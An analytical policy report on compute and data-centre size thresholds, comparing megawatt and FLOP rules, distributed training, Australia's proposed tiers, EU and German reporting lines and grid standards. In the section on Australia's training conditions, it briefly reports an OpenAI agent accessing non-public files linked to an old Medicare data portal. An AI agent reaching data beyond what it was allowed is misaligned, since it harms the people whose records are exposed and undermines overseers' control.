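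A data centre can therefore be too small for a megawatt rule and still train a model well above the computing thresholds. Australia proposes to exempt sites below 30 MW from all its data-centre standards, yet a 29 MW site could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about nine days and 10^26 FLOP in about 90. The chips would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out small firms. The site also wouldn't keep up with the leading AI developers, because it would need well over two years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

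Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an older report, projected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, supporting training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A 1-gigawatt campus of Blackwell racks would need about 260 days to perform 10^28 FLOP, so reaching the top of that range depends on the more efficient chips that the projection assumed.

### Why the equivalent megawatts fall

A fixed speed corresponds to less power with each generation of chips. The power needed for a given speed is

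grid power = (cluster speed ÷ chip speed) × power per chip × PUE.

The table gives the result for the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, counting 16-bit operations and each chip's share of its server's power.

| Nvidia chip | Introduced | Speed per chip | Power per chip | Grid power for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 0.8 kW | about 320 MW |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 1.3 kW | about 160 MW |
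| Blackwell, in a rack | 2024 | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.8 kW | about 90 MW |

When the order appeared, a site using the best chips on sale needed about 160 MW to reach the FLOP/s threshold. A government that had set its threshold at 160 MW instead, because grid figures are easier to check, would now miss Blackwell clusters between 90 and 160 MW, even though they reach the FLOP/s threshold. A fixed FLOP/s threshold will cover smaller and smaller sites as chips become more efficient. If the next generation halves the power needed again, a site of about 45 MW will reach it.

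The count also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A Blackwell chip does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the 2023 order did not state which to use. An 8-bit count would lower the threshold's power equivalent to 45 MW with today's racks. The export rules avoid this problem because their unit multiplies speed by the number of bits.

Some researchers want much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for an international agreement on AI, and separates speeds that would need a licence or monitoring from speeds the agreement would prohibit. Aguirre's proposal sets these two thresholds at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 0.9 MW and 90 MW with Blackwell racks. Miotti's thresholds are ten times lower, equivalent to about 90 kW and 9 MW. A proposal by Scher starts regulating at 16 H100s, which draw about 25 kW, half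 as much as an office server room with ten ordinary racks. Grid companies would not notice a cluster that small, so enforcing the limit would depend on tracking chips, and measuring power would help little.

Power records are more useful as a check on larger sites. If a developer claims to have used 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a 30 MW site in 60 days, the claim is plausible, because the site could have done about 7 × 10^25 in that time at 40% utilisation. A claim of 5 × 10^26 would be implausible, since even at full speed the chips could have done only 1.7 × 10^26. Regulators can use the records to work out the most computing a site could have done, but not what the chips were doing. They currently rely on figures that developers report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to verify them.

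### Training across several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two practices. In distributed training, one company coordinates chips in several distant places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their own computers and nobody is in overall charge. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

In the usual method of training a model across several sites, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results. The connection between them has to be fast enough that the chips don't spend too long waiting. Companies have an ordinary reason to split training, because it is often easier to find 200 MW in each of five places than 1,000 MW in one.

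Measured throughput losses are small when the links between sites are good. NVIDIA trained a model on 3,072 chips, split evenly between a site near Chicago and one in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away, and kept over 96% of single-site throughput. NVIDIA sells the equipment, and the test used less than a quarter of the chips in the 30 MW example, so a frontier run might lose more. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from March 2025, accepted that training across distance was feasible but expected it to be less efficient.

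Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites beside existing gas power plants and linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. The main drawbacks are the need to build the fibre network and the more complicated operation, which the developer would weigh against the difficulty of finding 10 gigawatts in one place.

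Training over the ordinary internet is further behind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that such training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at frontier scale, but judged that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing this decade.

These findings matter most for rules that apply to single buildings. Under the 2023 order, a company with 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in each of two towns would have had no cluster to report, although its total capacity would have been 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The aggregation tests described earlier would mostly not help, because they rely on sites being close together, and fibre can link sites 1,000 km apart.

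Grid rules are much less affected. In Epoch AI's scheme the average site would draw about 435 MW, far above any megawatt threshold in this field, and getting every site below 30 MW would take at least 334 of them. Even then, each site would add load only to its local grid, so a grid rule could reasonably treat the sites separately, while a safety rule would need to add them up.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concluded that distributed training makes evasion more feasible and that rules on models need support from rules on hardware. Its recommendations include registering clusters above a certain speed or amount of chip memory, tracking chips, examining company accounts and protecting whistleblowers. The registration threshold would have to be well below the size at which a single site could train a frontier model, since otherwise a developer could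 still combine several unregistered sites. A threshold that low would cover many universities and ordinary companies, so a light duty such as a one-page filing would be more suitable than a licence.

### Australia's conditions for AI training

Australia is considering rules for both data centres and AI developers. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper published in September by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), covers large data centres and AI training in separate parts. According to Mondaq (2026), developers authorised to do large-scale training in the country could have to meet minimum safety and security expectations and report AI incidents to the authorities. The government also asked what information developers should provide and how the conditions could keep up with changes in technology.

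Mondaq's account gives megawatt tiers for buildings but no FLOP figure for "large-scale" training. The term was already vague in August, when the federal and state governments agreed that the Commonwealth would legislate in early 2027. Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* found it unclear what the conditions "associated with delivering AI training" referred to.

If the government based its training conditions on the building tiers, a 120 MW data centre that hosts bank and government systems would face them for no reason, and a 29 MW cluster that trained a model to 10^26 FLOP would avoid them. A FLOP threshold would target training better, but the government would have to decide whether to count only the computation done in Australia. If it did, a developer could stay under the threshold by doing a tenth of a run there and the rest in the United States.

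Australian agencies want more training in the country. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads Australia's cyberintelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary inquiry that access to frontier models was a "matter of urgency", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026). She suggested that the government could require developers to give it early access to new models for testing. At the time, her agency learned about misbehaving AI agents mostly from the press and voluntary conversations with the companies.

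Conditions on local training give the government leverage only over companies that choose to train locally. Strict conditions might put companies off, although an official from the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that copyright was their key concern.

In June an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an old Medicare data portal, an incident that came to light in late September. Conditions on training in Australia would not have applied to OpenAI, because no frontier models were trained there.

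On 10 November the government announced a broader plan. The protections would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to the ministers' statement in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, wherever those companies trained their models. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no start date and no thresholds for which companies or models it would cover. Frontier models are described only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge", and a company could not use that description to check whether it is covered.

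The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the consultation takes an intermediate position, recommending mandatory assurance and incident reporting for training and testing high-risk AI agents in Australia or with infrastructure located there. The infrastructure condition would cover a foreign developer that rents Australian machines from abroad, even if it sells nothing in the country.

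### Duties on the model or the developer

A duty tied to the model targets the source of the risk. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts all the computation used to train a model, so the total is the same whether the developer uses one building or twenty, or pauses halfway and moves the work to another country. A rule tied to the building would also burden the wrong party, since the owner of a rented data centre may not know what its tenants are training.

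Model thresholds also have gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists ways a developer might get round them, including distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may need relatively little computation yet have many of the same abilities. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* says that an efficient design below the threshold can produce more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one above it.

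*Beyond Training* (2026) also finds that none of the existing thresholds it compares applies to inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A model can often solve harder problems without extra training if it uses more computation on each question. But giving a finished model a hundred times more computing for inference does not affect whether it falls under a rule based on training FLOP. The paper therefore considers training thresholds useful as a first filter but not as a way to govern models after training.

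A duty tied to the developer could cover these cases, because it would apply to everything the company does, including small models, internal use and inference. California combines this approach with a computing threshold. Its law applies some duties to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and heavier ones only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But requiring both conditions creates the same weakness as in the Dutch rule on hyperscale sites, because a well-funded new laboratory with little revenue could train a very large model and still escape the heavier duties.

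Rules on developers also require an identifiable developer. Decentralised training may not have one, in which case only a rule about chips or clusters would have an identifiable owner to apply to. This is a reason to keep some reporting requirements on hardware, but a weak reason to put model-safety duties on data centres, because decentralised projects are far from frontier scale.

Another option is to measure what a model can do. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Passing each limit would require adequate safeguards. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A model that gives the correct next word a probability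 of one in four each time has a perplexity of 4.

Perplexity would avoid some of the problems with FLOP, since an efficient model would get no credit for having used less computation. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also expected it to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at software or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable.

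## Low reporting lines, tiers and cumulative limits

A single threshold, whether in megawatts or FLOP, exempts everything below it. Governments have tried to narrow this exemption by adding lower thresholds with lighter duties, or by counting all of one owner's sites together. Some also let officials apply a rule to smaller sites case by case. The effect of these measures depends on how much capacity falls below the main threshold.

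### Sites covered and megawatts covered

A threshold's coverage is the share of the industry it reaches, counted in sites or in megawatts. The two shares can differ widely. Ofgem's grid queue shows what developers have requested in Great Britain, while a recent Australian count covers existing data centres. Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* reports that the industry body Data Centres Australia and the research firm DC Byte found 163 sites with a combined 1.6 GW of computing capacity. Only four were larger than 100 MW.

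The Australian count doesn't give the size of each site, but it limits how many can be large. The four biggest account for more than 400 MW of the total, leaving less than 1,200 MW for the other 159. At most about 40 of those can reach 30 MW, so at least 119 of the 163 sites, or 73%, are smaller than 30 MW.

| Threshold | British projects covered | British capacity covered | Existing Australian sites covered |
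|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 97% | 99.9% | at most 76% |
| 30 MW | 82–97% | at least 99% | at most 27% |
| 50 MW | 82% | 98% | at most 17% |
| 100 MW | 65% | 93% | 2% |

In Britain, raising a threshold from 10 MW to 100 MW would exempt about a third of projects but only 7% of capacity. In Australia, a 100 MW threshold covers 2% of sites and at least a quarter of capacity. Sites above 30 MW there could account for anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of the capacity, depending on how many mid-sized sites there are.

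The Australian figures are for computing capacity, while the government's proposed rules use connection capacity. At a PUE of 1.3, a 100 MW connection supports 77 MW of computing, so a few more than four sites may already exceed that threshold.

Australia's planned data centres look more like those in the British queue. Developers are planning another 52 sites above 100 MW, which would add at least 5,200 MW if all were fully built. The industry forecasts only 3,900 MW for the whole country in 2030, so many of these sites will open in stages, open later or never be built. Still, a 100 MW threshold, which covers four sites today, would cover most of the planned capacity. A much lower threshold would cover many more sites but little more of that capacity.

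Even the number of sites is uncertain. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the rules for the country's main electricity market. Its *Improving the NEM access standards* (2026) cites a website that lists 227 data centres in six Australian cities, 64 more than the industry counted nationwide. The extra sites are probably small. A government can't tell how many sites its threshold misses until somebody has counted them, which is one reason to start with a duty to report.

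### Reporting from 500 kW

The European Commission set the EU's reporting threshold at 500 kW of installed IT demand, one sixtieth of Australia's proposed 30 MW threshold. A threshold this low, with a duty this light, gives hardly any developers a reason to build smaller to avoid it. Suppose the duty costs an operator $100,000 over the life of a site and each megawatt earns $2 million, as in the earlier examples. The developer would give up at most 50 kW to avoid the duty, so only plans between 500 and 550 kW would shrink.

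A low reporting line does not make operators comply. The 36% reporting rate that IIR gives comes from the Commission's first assessment, EY's *First Technical Report* (2025), which covered reports filed in 2024. That rate implies roughly 2,140 eligible sites, of which about 1,370 did not report.

Those 1,370 sites almost certainly have more total capacity than the ones the threshold exempts. Each has at least 500 kW of IT demand and each exempt site has less, so it would take more than 1,370 exempt sites to equal them. The Commission would therefore have gained less by lowering the threshold than by getting the eligible operators to report.

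Many of the missing sites are also far above the reporting minimum. According to the Uptime Institute (2026), several large cloud companies have refused to report and have told the colocation operators they rent from not to report on buildings where they are the only tenant. The operators worry about confidentiality, although the Commission assured them in February 2025 that its database was secure. The Netherlands had passed a law to publish the submitted data and put all the 2024 forms online, and operators fear that other countries will do the same.

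The shortfall also has more ordinary explanations. The scheme was in its first year in 2024, some countries had not yet written the duty into national law, and the number of eligible sites is only an estimate. These may account for much of the shortfall among smaller operators, but they don't explain why companies with large legal departments declined to report.

Averages that leave out the largest sites also make the industry look less efficient than it is, because larger data centres tend to have a better PUE. The European Commission is preparing a rating scheme and has announced work on minimum performance standards, and it plans to use the reported data for both. If standards that are costly to meet later apply from 500 kW, small operators will have a much stronger reason to stay below that threshold.

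The Commission could publish only totals, as it does on its public dashboard, and fine operators who don't report. Publishing each site's figures would be more useful to neighbours and researchers. But a government that publishes everything without enforcing the reporting duty risks getting data only from operators willing to have it published.

### Germany's lower line

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as parliament passed it in 2023, covers data centres with a non-redundant connected load of at least 300 kW, so spare equipment doesn't count. The threshold is equivalent to about 60 ordinary racks, which a mid-sized hospital group or a university might have. If the figure includes cooling, a site with a PUE of 1.5 reaches it at 200 kW of IT load, less than half the EU threshold.

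The German duties are heavier than the European ones. The act required operators to report to a national register, and to get half their electricity from renewable sources from 2024 and all of it from 2027. Data centres that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years.

A low threshold leaves very little of the industry outside the rules, but it imposes duties designed for large buildings on small ones. Hyperscale sites reach a PUE of 1.2 fairly easily because they have efficient cooling plants. A 350 kW hall in the basement of an office block may need a new cooling system to match that, and its owner might rent cloud servers instead. That could save energy, since large sites are usually more efficient, but a law on energy use would have pushed small operators to stop running their own computers. The EU avoids some of this by starting its waste-heat duty at 1 MW, so the smallest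 sites it covers only have to report.

### Australia's route to a number

Australia initially set no numerical size threshold for data centres. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 aimed to attract them, and reported that the country ranked second in the world as a destination for them, after the United States. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, published in March 2026, covered new and expanded developments but excluded "small-scale edge or on-site enterprise data centres" without defining "small-scale".

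That vagueness was acceptable in a document that changed nobody's legal obligations. If a developer thought its site was small-scale and the department disagreed, there were few consequences. It became a problem once the government decided to make the expectations binding.

On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that large data centres would have to be net generators of renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Australia’s data centre energy rules take shape as AEMC publishes framework*. White & Case's *Australian AI update* (2026) reported that the government was aiming to legislate early in 2027 and had set up an Office of AI to coordinate the work. Also in July, the AEMC (2026) recommended four policies to make data centres offset their demand. These policies could apply to every type of grid-connected data centre above "a certain threshold size".

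In August the National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the heads of the states and territories, agreed that large data centres needed mandatory national standards on energy, water and land use, according to the Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026). The energy minister, Chris Bowen, promised binding standards "across the country without exception", with 100% renewable power. He also said state-owned fossil-fuel assets could be allowed, case by case, to supply data centres. The Climate Council, a campaign group, objected to this in *Confirmation on renewable-powered data centres welcome, but risks remain*.

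A month later the PM&C consultation paper put forward a size exemption as well. The tiers depend on a facility's ultimate connection capacity:

| Tier | Connection capacity | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30 MW | None under the national standards |
| 2 | 30–100 MW | Baseline, still to be decided |
| 3 | Above 100 MW, or a combined portfolio of 150 MW | Full |

Mondaq reports that the full duties would require a large data centre to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all its demand, cut consumption at peak times, and avoid raising costs for other electricity users. It would also have to use recycled or non-drinking water, consult the affected communities and support workforce training.

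Basing tiers on "ultimate" capacity prevents most use of phasing to enter a lower tier. A developer that plans 120 MW can't start in the middle tier by connecting only the first 60 MW, provided the later phases are on record. A developer that hasn't disclosed them could still start there and stay until it applied to expand. The government also has to decide how to treat projects that are under way but not yet running when the law takes effect. It could require those above the threshold to submit a compliance plan during development.

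### Two sites of 70 MW, and a third

A middle tier reduces the jump in compliance costs at the upper threshold, but only modestly. Suppose each megawatt earns $2 million, the full duties cost $0.4 million per megawatt and the baseline duties cost $0.1 million per megawatt. With a single threshold at 100 MW, developers would shrink any plan between 100 and 125 MW to just under 100 MW. With a middle tier starting at 30 MW, a site just under 100 MW earns about $190 million instead of $200 million, so developers would shrink only plans up to about 119 MW. The middle tier would also create a much smaller incentive to stay below 30 MW, which would affect plans up to about 31.6 MW.

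The jump would disappear if the heavier duty applied only to the megawatts above 100. This would be easy for renewable generation, where a 110 MW site could offset 10 MW of its demand in full and the rest at the lower rate. It wouldn't work for community consultation, because a developer can't consult neighbours about only part of a building.

The portfolio limit is for companies that own several mid-sized sites.

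| Sites with one owner | Combined capacity | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| One of 110 MW | 110 MW | 3 |
| Two of 70 MW | 140 MW | 2 |
| Three of 70 MW | 210 MW | 3 |
| Six of 25 MW | 150 MW | 3 if small sites count, otherwise 1 |

An owner with two 70 MW sites therefore stays in the middle tier with 140 MW, while an owner with a single 110 MW site has the full duties. A third 70 MW site would put all three under the full duties. The cumulative limit makes it harder to avoid those duties by splitting a campus across different towns, which gets round the American site-based rules described earlier.

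The limit creates its own notch. With the same invented figures, the two 70 MW sites earn $266 million after the baseline duties. If the owner expanded one of them by 20 MW, the total would pass 150 MW and the full duties would apply to all 160 MW, reducing earnings to $256 million. An expansion of less than 10 MW would still raise earnings, but one of between 10 and about 26 MW would reduce them. A newcomer with no other sites could build the same 20 MW and be exempt. Whether that is a fault depends on the government's aim, since some governments would welcome new companies.

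The effect of a cumulative limit also depends on whose portfolio the government counts. An infrastructure fund may own a building that a specialist company runs and a cloud company rents. If the limit applies to owners, a cloud company could rent 50 MW from each of four landlords without its 200 MW being counted together. If it applies to operators, the fund could spread its buildings among several of them. The law would also need to define affiliates, because otherwise a company could put each site in a separate subsidiary.

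The case for a portfolio limit is strongest for the duty to build renewable generation. Three 70 MW sites need as much extra power from the electricity system as one 210 MW site, and a company with that much capacity can afford to sign a contract with a wind farm. The case is weak for noise, water and consultation, because the neighbours of a 70 MW data centre are no worse off if its owner has two more in other states. The government could apply the energy duties based on a company's combined capacity and the local duties based on the capacity of each site.

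### What the "massive loophole" was

On 18 September, Hannam (2026), in *Massive loophole*, reported doubts about whether the consultation paper's proposals would make data centres run on new renewable power and keep their emissions down. The loophole in the title refers to this concern, not to the 30 MW exemption.

A renewable certificate represents one megawatt-hour of electricity from a renewable plant, and a company "retires" it to claim that power as its own. The paper proposes that large data centres retire enough certificates to match their annual consumption. Under the proposal, they could buy certificates through long-term contracts, from electricity retailers or on the spot market.

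A data centre that draws 70 MW on average uses about 613,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it needs 613,000 certificates. A new wind farm that produced them would need a capacity of about 200 MW, assuming it averages 35% of its maximum output. But certificates bought on the spot market might come from wind farms that opened ten years ago. The company would then hold enough certificates, but the extra electricity would come from whichever plants had capacity to spare, which at night might burn coal. The proposed duty to bring forward new generation is meant to prevent this. Whether it does depends on how strictly the law defines "new" and whether certificates alone count as proof.

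Hannam (2026), in *Giant loophole*, reported in mid-November, after submissions had closed on 9 October, that renewable developers still disagreed about how to treat certificates for data centres. Even a perfect size threshold would not settle this disagreement, because all the data centres involved could be well above 100 MW and fully compliant.

### New South Wales starts at 15 MW

The states are setting their own thresholds. New South Wales is amending its law to let the energy minister set up grid access schemes for data centres of 15 MW or more, according to Clayton Utz's *Transgrid's new Network Capacity Allocation Policy*. Transgrid, which runs the state's high-voltage network, applies its own capacity allocation policy only from 30 MW.

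The state probably chose a lower threshold because many data centres are concentrated in the same parts of Sydney. Corrs Chambers Westgarth reports a proposed upgrade fee of A$200,000 per megawatt in the region around Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong, and half that elsewhere. Applicants would also post an entry bond of A$30,000 per megawatt, to discourage speculative requests. A 15 MW site in Sydney would pay a fee of A$3 million and a bond of A$450,000. If a megawatt earned A$2 million, developers would gain from shrinking a project to avoid the fee only if they had planned between 15 and about 16.7 MW.

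Another part of the plan works without a size threshold. Mallesons reports that network companies would have to forecast demand at least quarterly for each bulk supply point, where the high-voltage grid feeds a local network. Five 14 MW data centres connected to the same bulk supply point would fall outside the access scheme, but the forecast would include their combined 70 MW, whoever owned them.

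Victoria's government approved a plan to make electricity distributors alert the energy minister before connecting any project above 30 MW. Its officials had warned in March that the government lacked oversight of how data centres would affect the grid, according to The Straits Times' *Australian energy officials warned of data centre risk*.

So an Australian data centre could come under several sets of rules with different thresholds, even before local planning law:

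| Size | Proposed national standards | Access scheme, if in New South Wales | Alert to the minister, if in Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Excluded | No | No |
| 20 MW | Excluded | Possible | No |
| 50 MW | Baseline | Possible | Yes |
| 120 MW | Full | Possible | Yes |

A 20 MW site would count as small under Commonwealth rules and large under New South Wales rules. That difference is fine if each threshold suits its own duty, but a developer choosing between Sydney and Melbourne has to learn two sets of rules, which the national standards were partly meant to avoid.

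### From 5 MW to 30 MW on the grid

The AEMC proposes to raise a threshold, for a different reason. Data centres connect to the grid through power electronics, whose software determines how they respond to a disturbance. If the voltage dips for a fraction of a second, the site's backup supply can switch to batteries and stop drawing from the grid. The servers are unaffected, but the grid suddenly has more power than it needs. Motors in a mine or refinery mostly keep running through the same dip.

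The AEMC's March 2026 draft would require large loads of this kind to stay connected through specified disturbances and return to normal quickly afterwards. At present the national rules don't define "large". Network companies have been borrowing a 5 MW figure from a guideline on a related subject, with inconsistent results. For sites on local distribution networks, which account for all but about 1.5% of Australian data-centre consumption, the draft creates three tiers:

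| Tier | Rated size | How the grid standards apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30 MW | If the network company decides so |
| 2 | 30 to below 100 MW | If the network company decides so |
| 3 | 100 MW or more | Automatically |

Only sites in the upper two tiers count as large. The AEMC argues that costs should be proportionate to a site's effect on the system, and that standards similar to those in Texas, Ireland and Finland would let developers reuse their equipment and studies.

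### Sixty data centres in Virginia

When it announced the draft, the AEMC (2026) illustrated the danger with an event in Virginia in July 2024, when 60 data centres took 1,500 MW off the grid at once after a single fault. The average loss was 25 MW per site, below the 30 MW at which the AEMC proposes to classify a site as large. On the face of it, the example is evidence against the proposed threshold.

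The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1,500 MW was the power that the data centres were using at the time, according to iTnews' *AEMC draws up electricity rules for data centres in AI boom*, whereas the Australian tiers go by the rated size of the equipment. Data centres normally draw much less than their rated power. Australia's used about 3.9 TWh a year on the AEMC's figures, an average of 445 MW, while the industry later counted 1,600 MW of capacity. If the Virginian sites were drawing half their rated power, their average rated size was 50 MW and most might have been in the middle tier. If they were drawing 90%, the average was 28 MW and many would have been below the threshold.

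The average also doesn't show how much each site dropped. Ten sites dropping 100 MW each and fifty dropping 10 MW each would together give the same total. Without the individual figures, we can't tell from this event whether 30 MW is too high.

Size was only part of the problem. According to the investigation that the AEMC cited, the data centres had the same protective feature, which disconnected a site after too many faults in a short period. The grid operator didn't know about it. Sixty ordinary buildings with this setting looked harmless until they all disconnected together, whereas a single 1,500 MW campus would have been hard to overlook.

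Modelling by Australia's grid operator, AEMO, is stronger evidence against the higher threshold. AEMO simulated a fault in New South Wales and found that by 2029–30 the combined drop in demand from loads smaller than 40 MW would be at least as large as the loss of a single big industrial customer. The AEMC included this result in its draft, but also argues there that loads below 30 MW are unlikely to have a material effect on voltage stability across the system. Both statements can be true of one site at a time, but they are hard to reconcile once there are dozens of sites.

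The AEMC can reply that network companies are free to apply the standards to a 20 MW site, but the draft itself explains why they might not. Their main incentive is to protect their own networks, whereas many small sites together endanger the high-voltage grid upstream, which someone else runs.

A cheaper option would be to separate the rules on reporting from the rules on equipment. The draft would let network companies ask a data centre of any size how it would behave during a fault. If they had to ask every site of 5 MW or more and pass the answers to AEMO, they could find a shared setting like the one in Virginia before it caused trouble. Only the sites with a problem would then have to change anything, which would often mean altering software rather than buying equipment.

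The threshold may have changed since March. Submissions on the draft raised enough difficulties that the AEMC (2026) postponed its decision to 29 October and convened a working group in July to consider refining the tiers.

### Fixed lines and case-by-case powers

With a fixed threshold, developers know in advance whether the rules apply to a project and how much they would have to shrink it to avoid them. If officials decide case by case, developers have no set size to stay under, but they have to guess the outcome.

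Scotland made its rules more certain by requiring environmental assessments for data centres above 50 MW. The minister responsible, Hannah Mary Goodlad, said this would create "a level playing field for developers", according to LBC's *Large-scale data centres will require environmental assessment, says minister*. Few current proposals should fall below the threshold. The first 24 projects would use between 4.5 and 6 gigawatts in total, or roughly 200 MW each on average, according to Scottish Greens figures in ITPro's *Scotland promises greater scrutiny of hyperscale data center applications*.

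Pennsylvania's utility commission has adopted a model tariff, a template for the terms on which power companies connect large customers. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to customers of 50 MW or more, and to groups of nearby customers that total at least 100 MW. Power companies may also choose to apply it to customers below 50 MW. The threshold is based on a site's gross load, so a developer can't get under it by running gas engines on site, as it could if the threshold were based on connection capacity.

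Discretion below the line weakens the incentive to build small. Call the chance that the power company applies the tariff to a project just under the threshold q. With a duty costing F, earnings of b per megawatt and a threshold of T, shrinking now pays only when

n < T + (1 − q)F/b.

In the earlier example of a $20 million duty at 50 MW, developers shrank plans of up to 60 MW. If there were a 50% chance that the duty would apply even after they shrank their plans, they would shrink only plans of up to 55 MW.

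This raises costs for honest small projects. A company that only ever wanted 45 MW now faces an even chance of a $20 million cost, or $10 million on average, and its bank may assume it will have to pay the full amount. Power companies can reduce that burden by using their discretion only in certain cases, such as when a 49 MW site has bought enough land for 200 MW. They could publish these grounds in advance and decide within a fixed time of the application.

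It also matters who has the discretion. A power company that earns a return on new substations may be glad to connect a large customer and slow to impose extra terms on it, although Pennsylvania's commission reviews each company's tariff. In Australia, the AEMC found that the treatment of similar sites varied between network companies, causing delay and extra cost. Its draft grid rules would still let those companies decide for every site below 100 MW on a local network, which includes nearly all of Australia's current data centres.

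Officials can also use case-by-case powers to exempt large projects, as Australia may do for data centres that run on state-owned coal or gas plants. Britain's opt-in planning route already lets developers ask for the decision-maker they prefer. If a power is meant to cover projects below a threshold, the law can let officials add projects but not remove them. An Australian minister could then bring a 29 MW cluster of AI chips under the standards, but would have to go back to parliament to exempt a 300 MW one.
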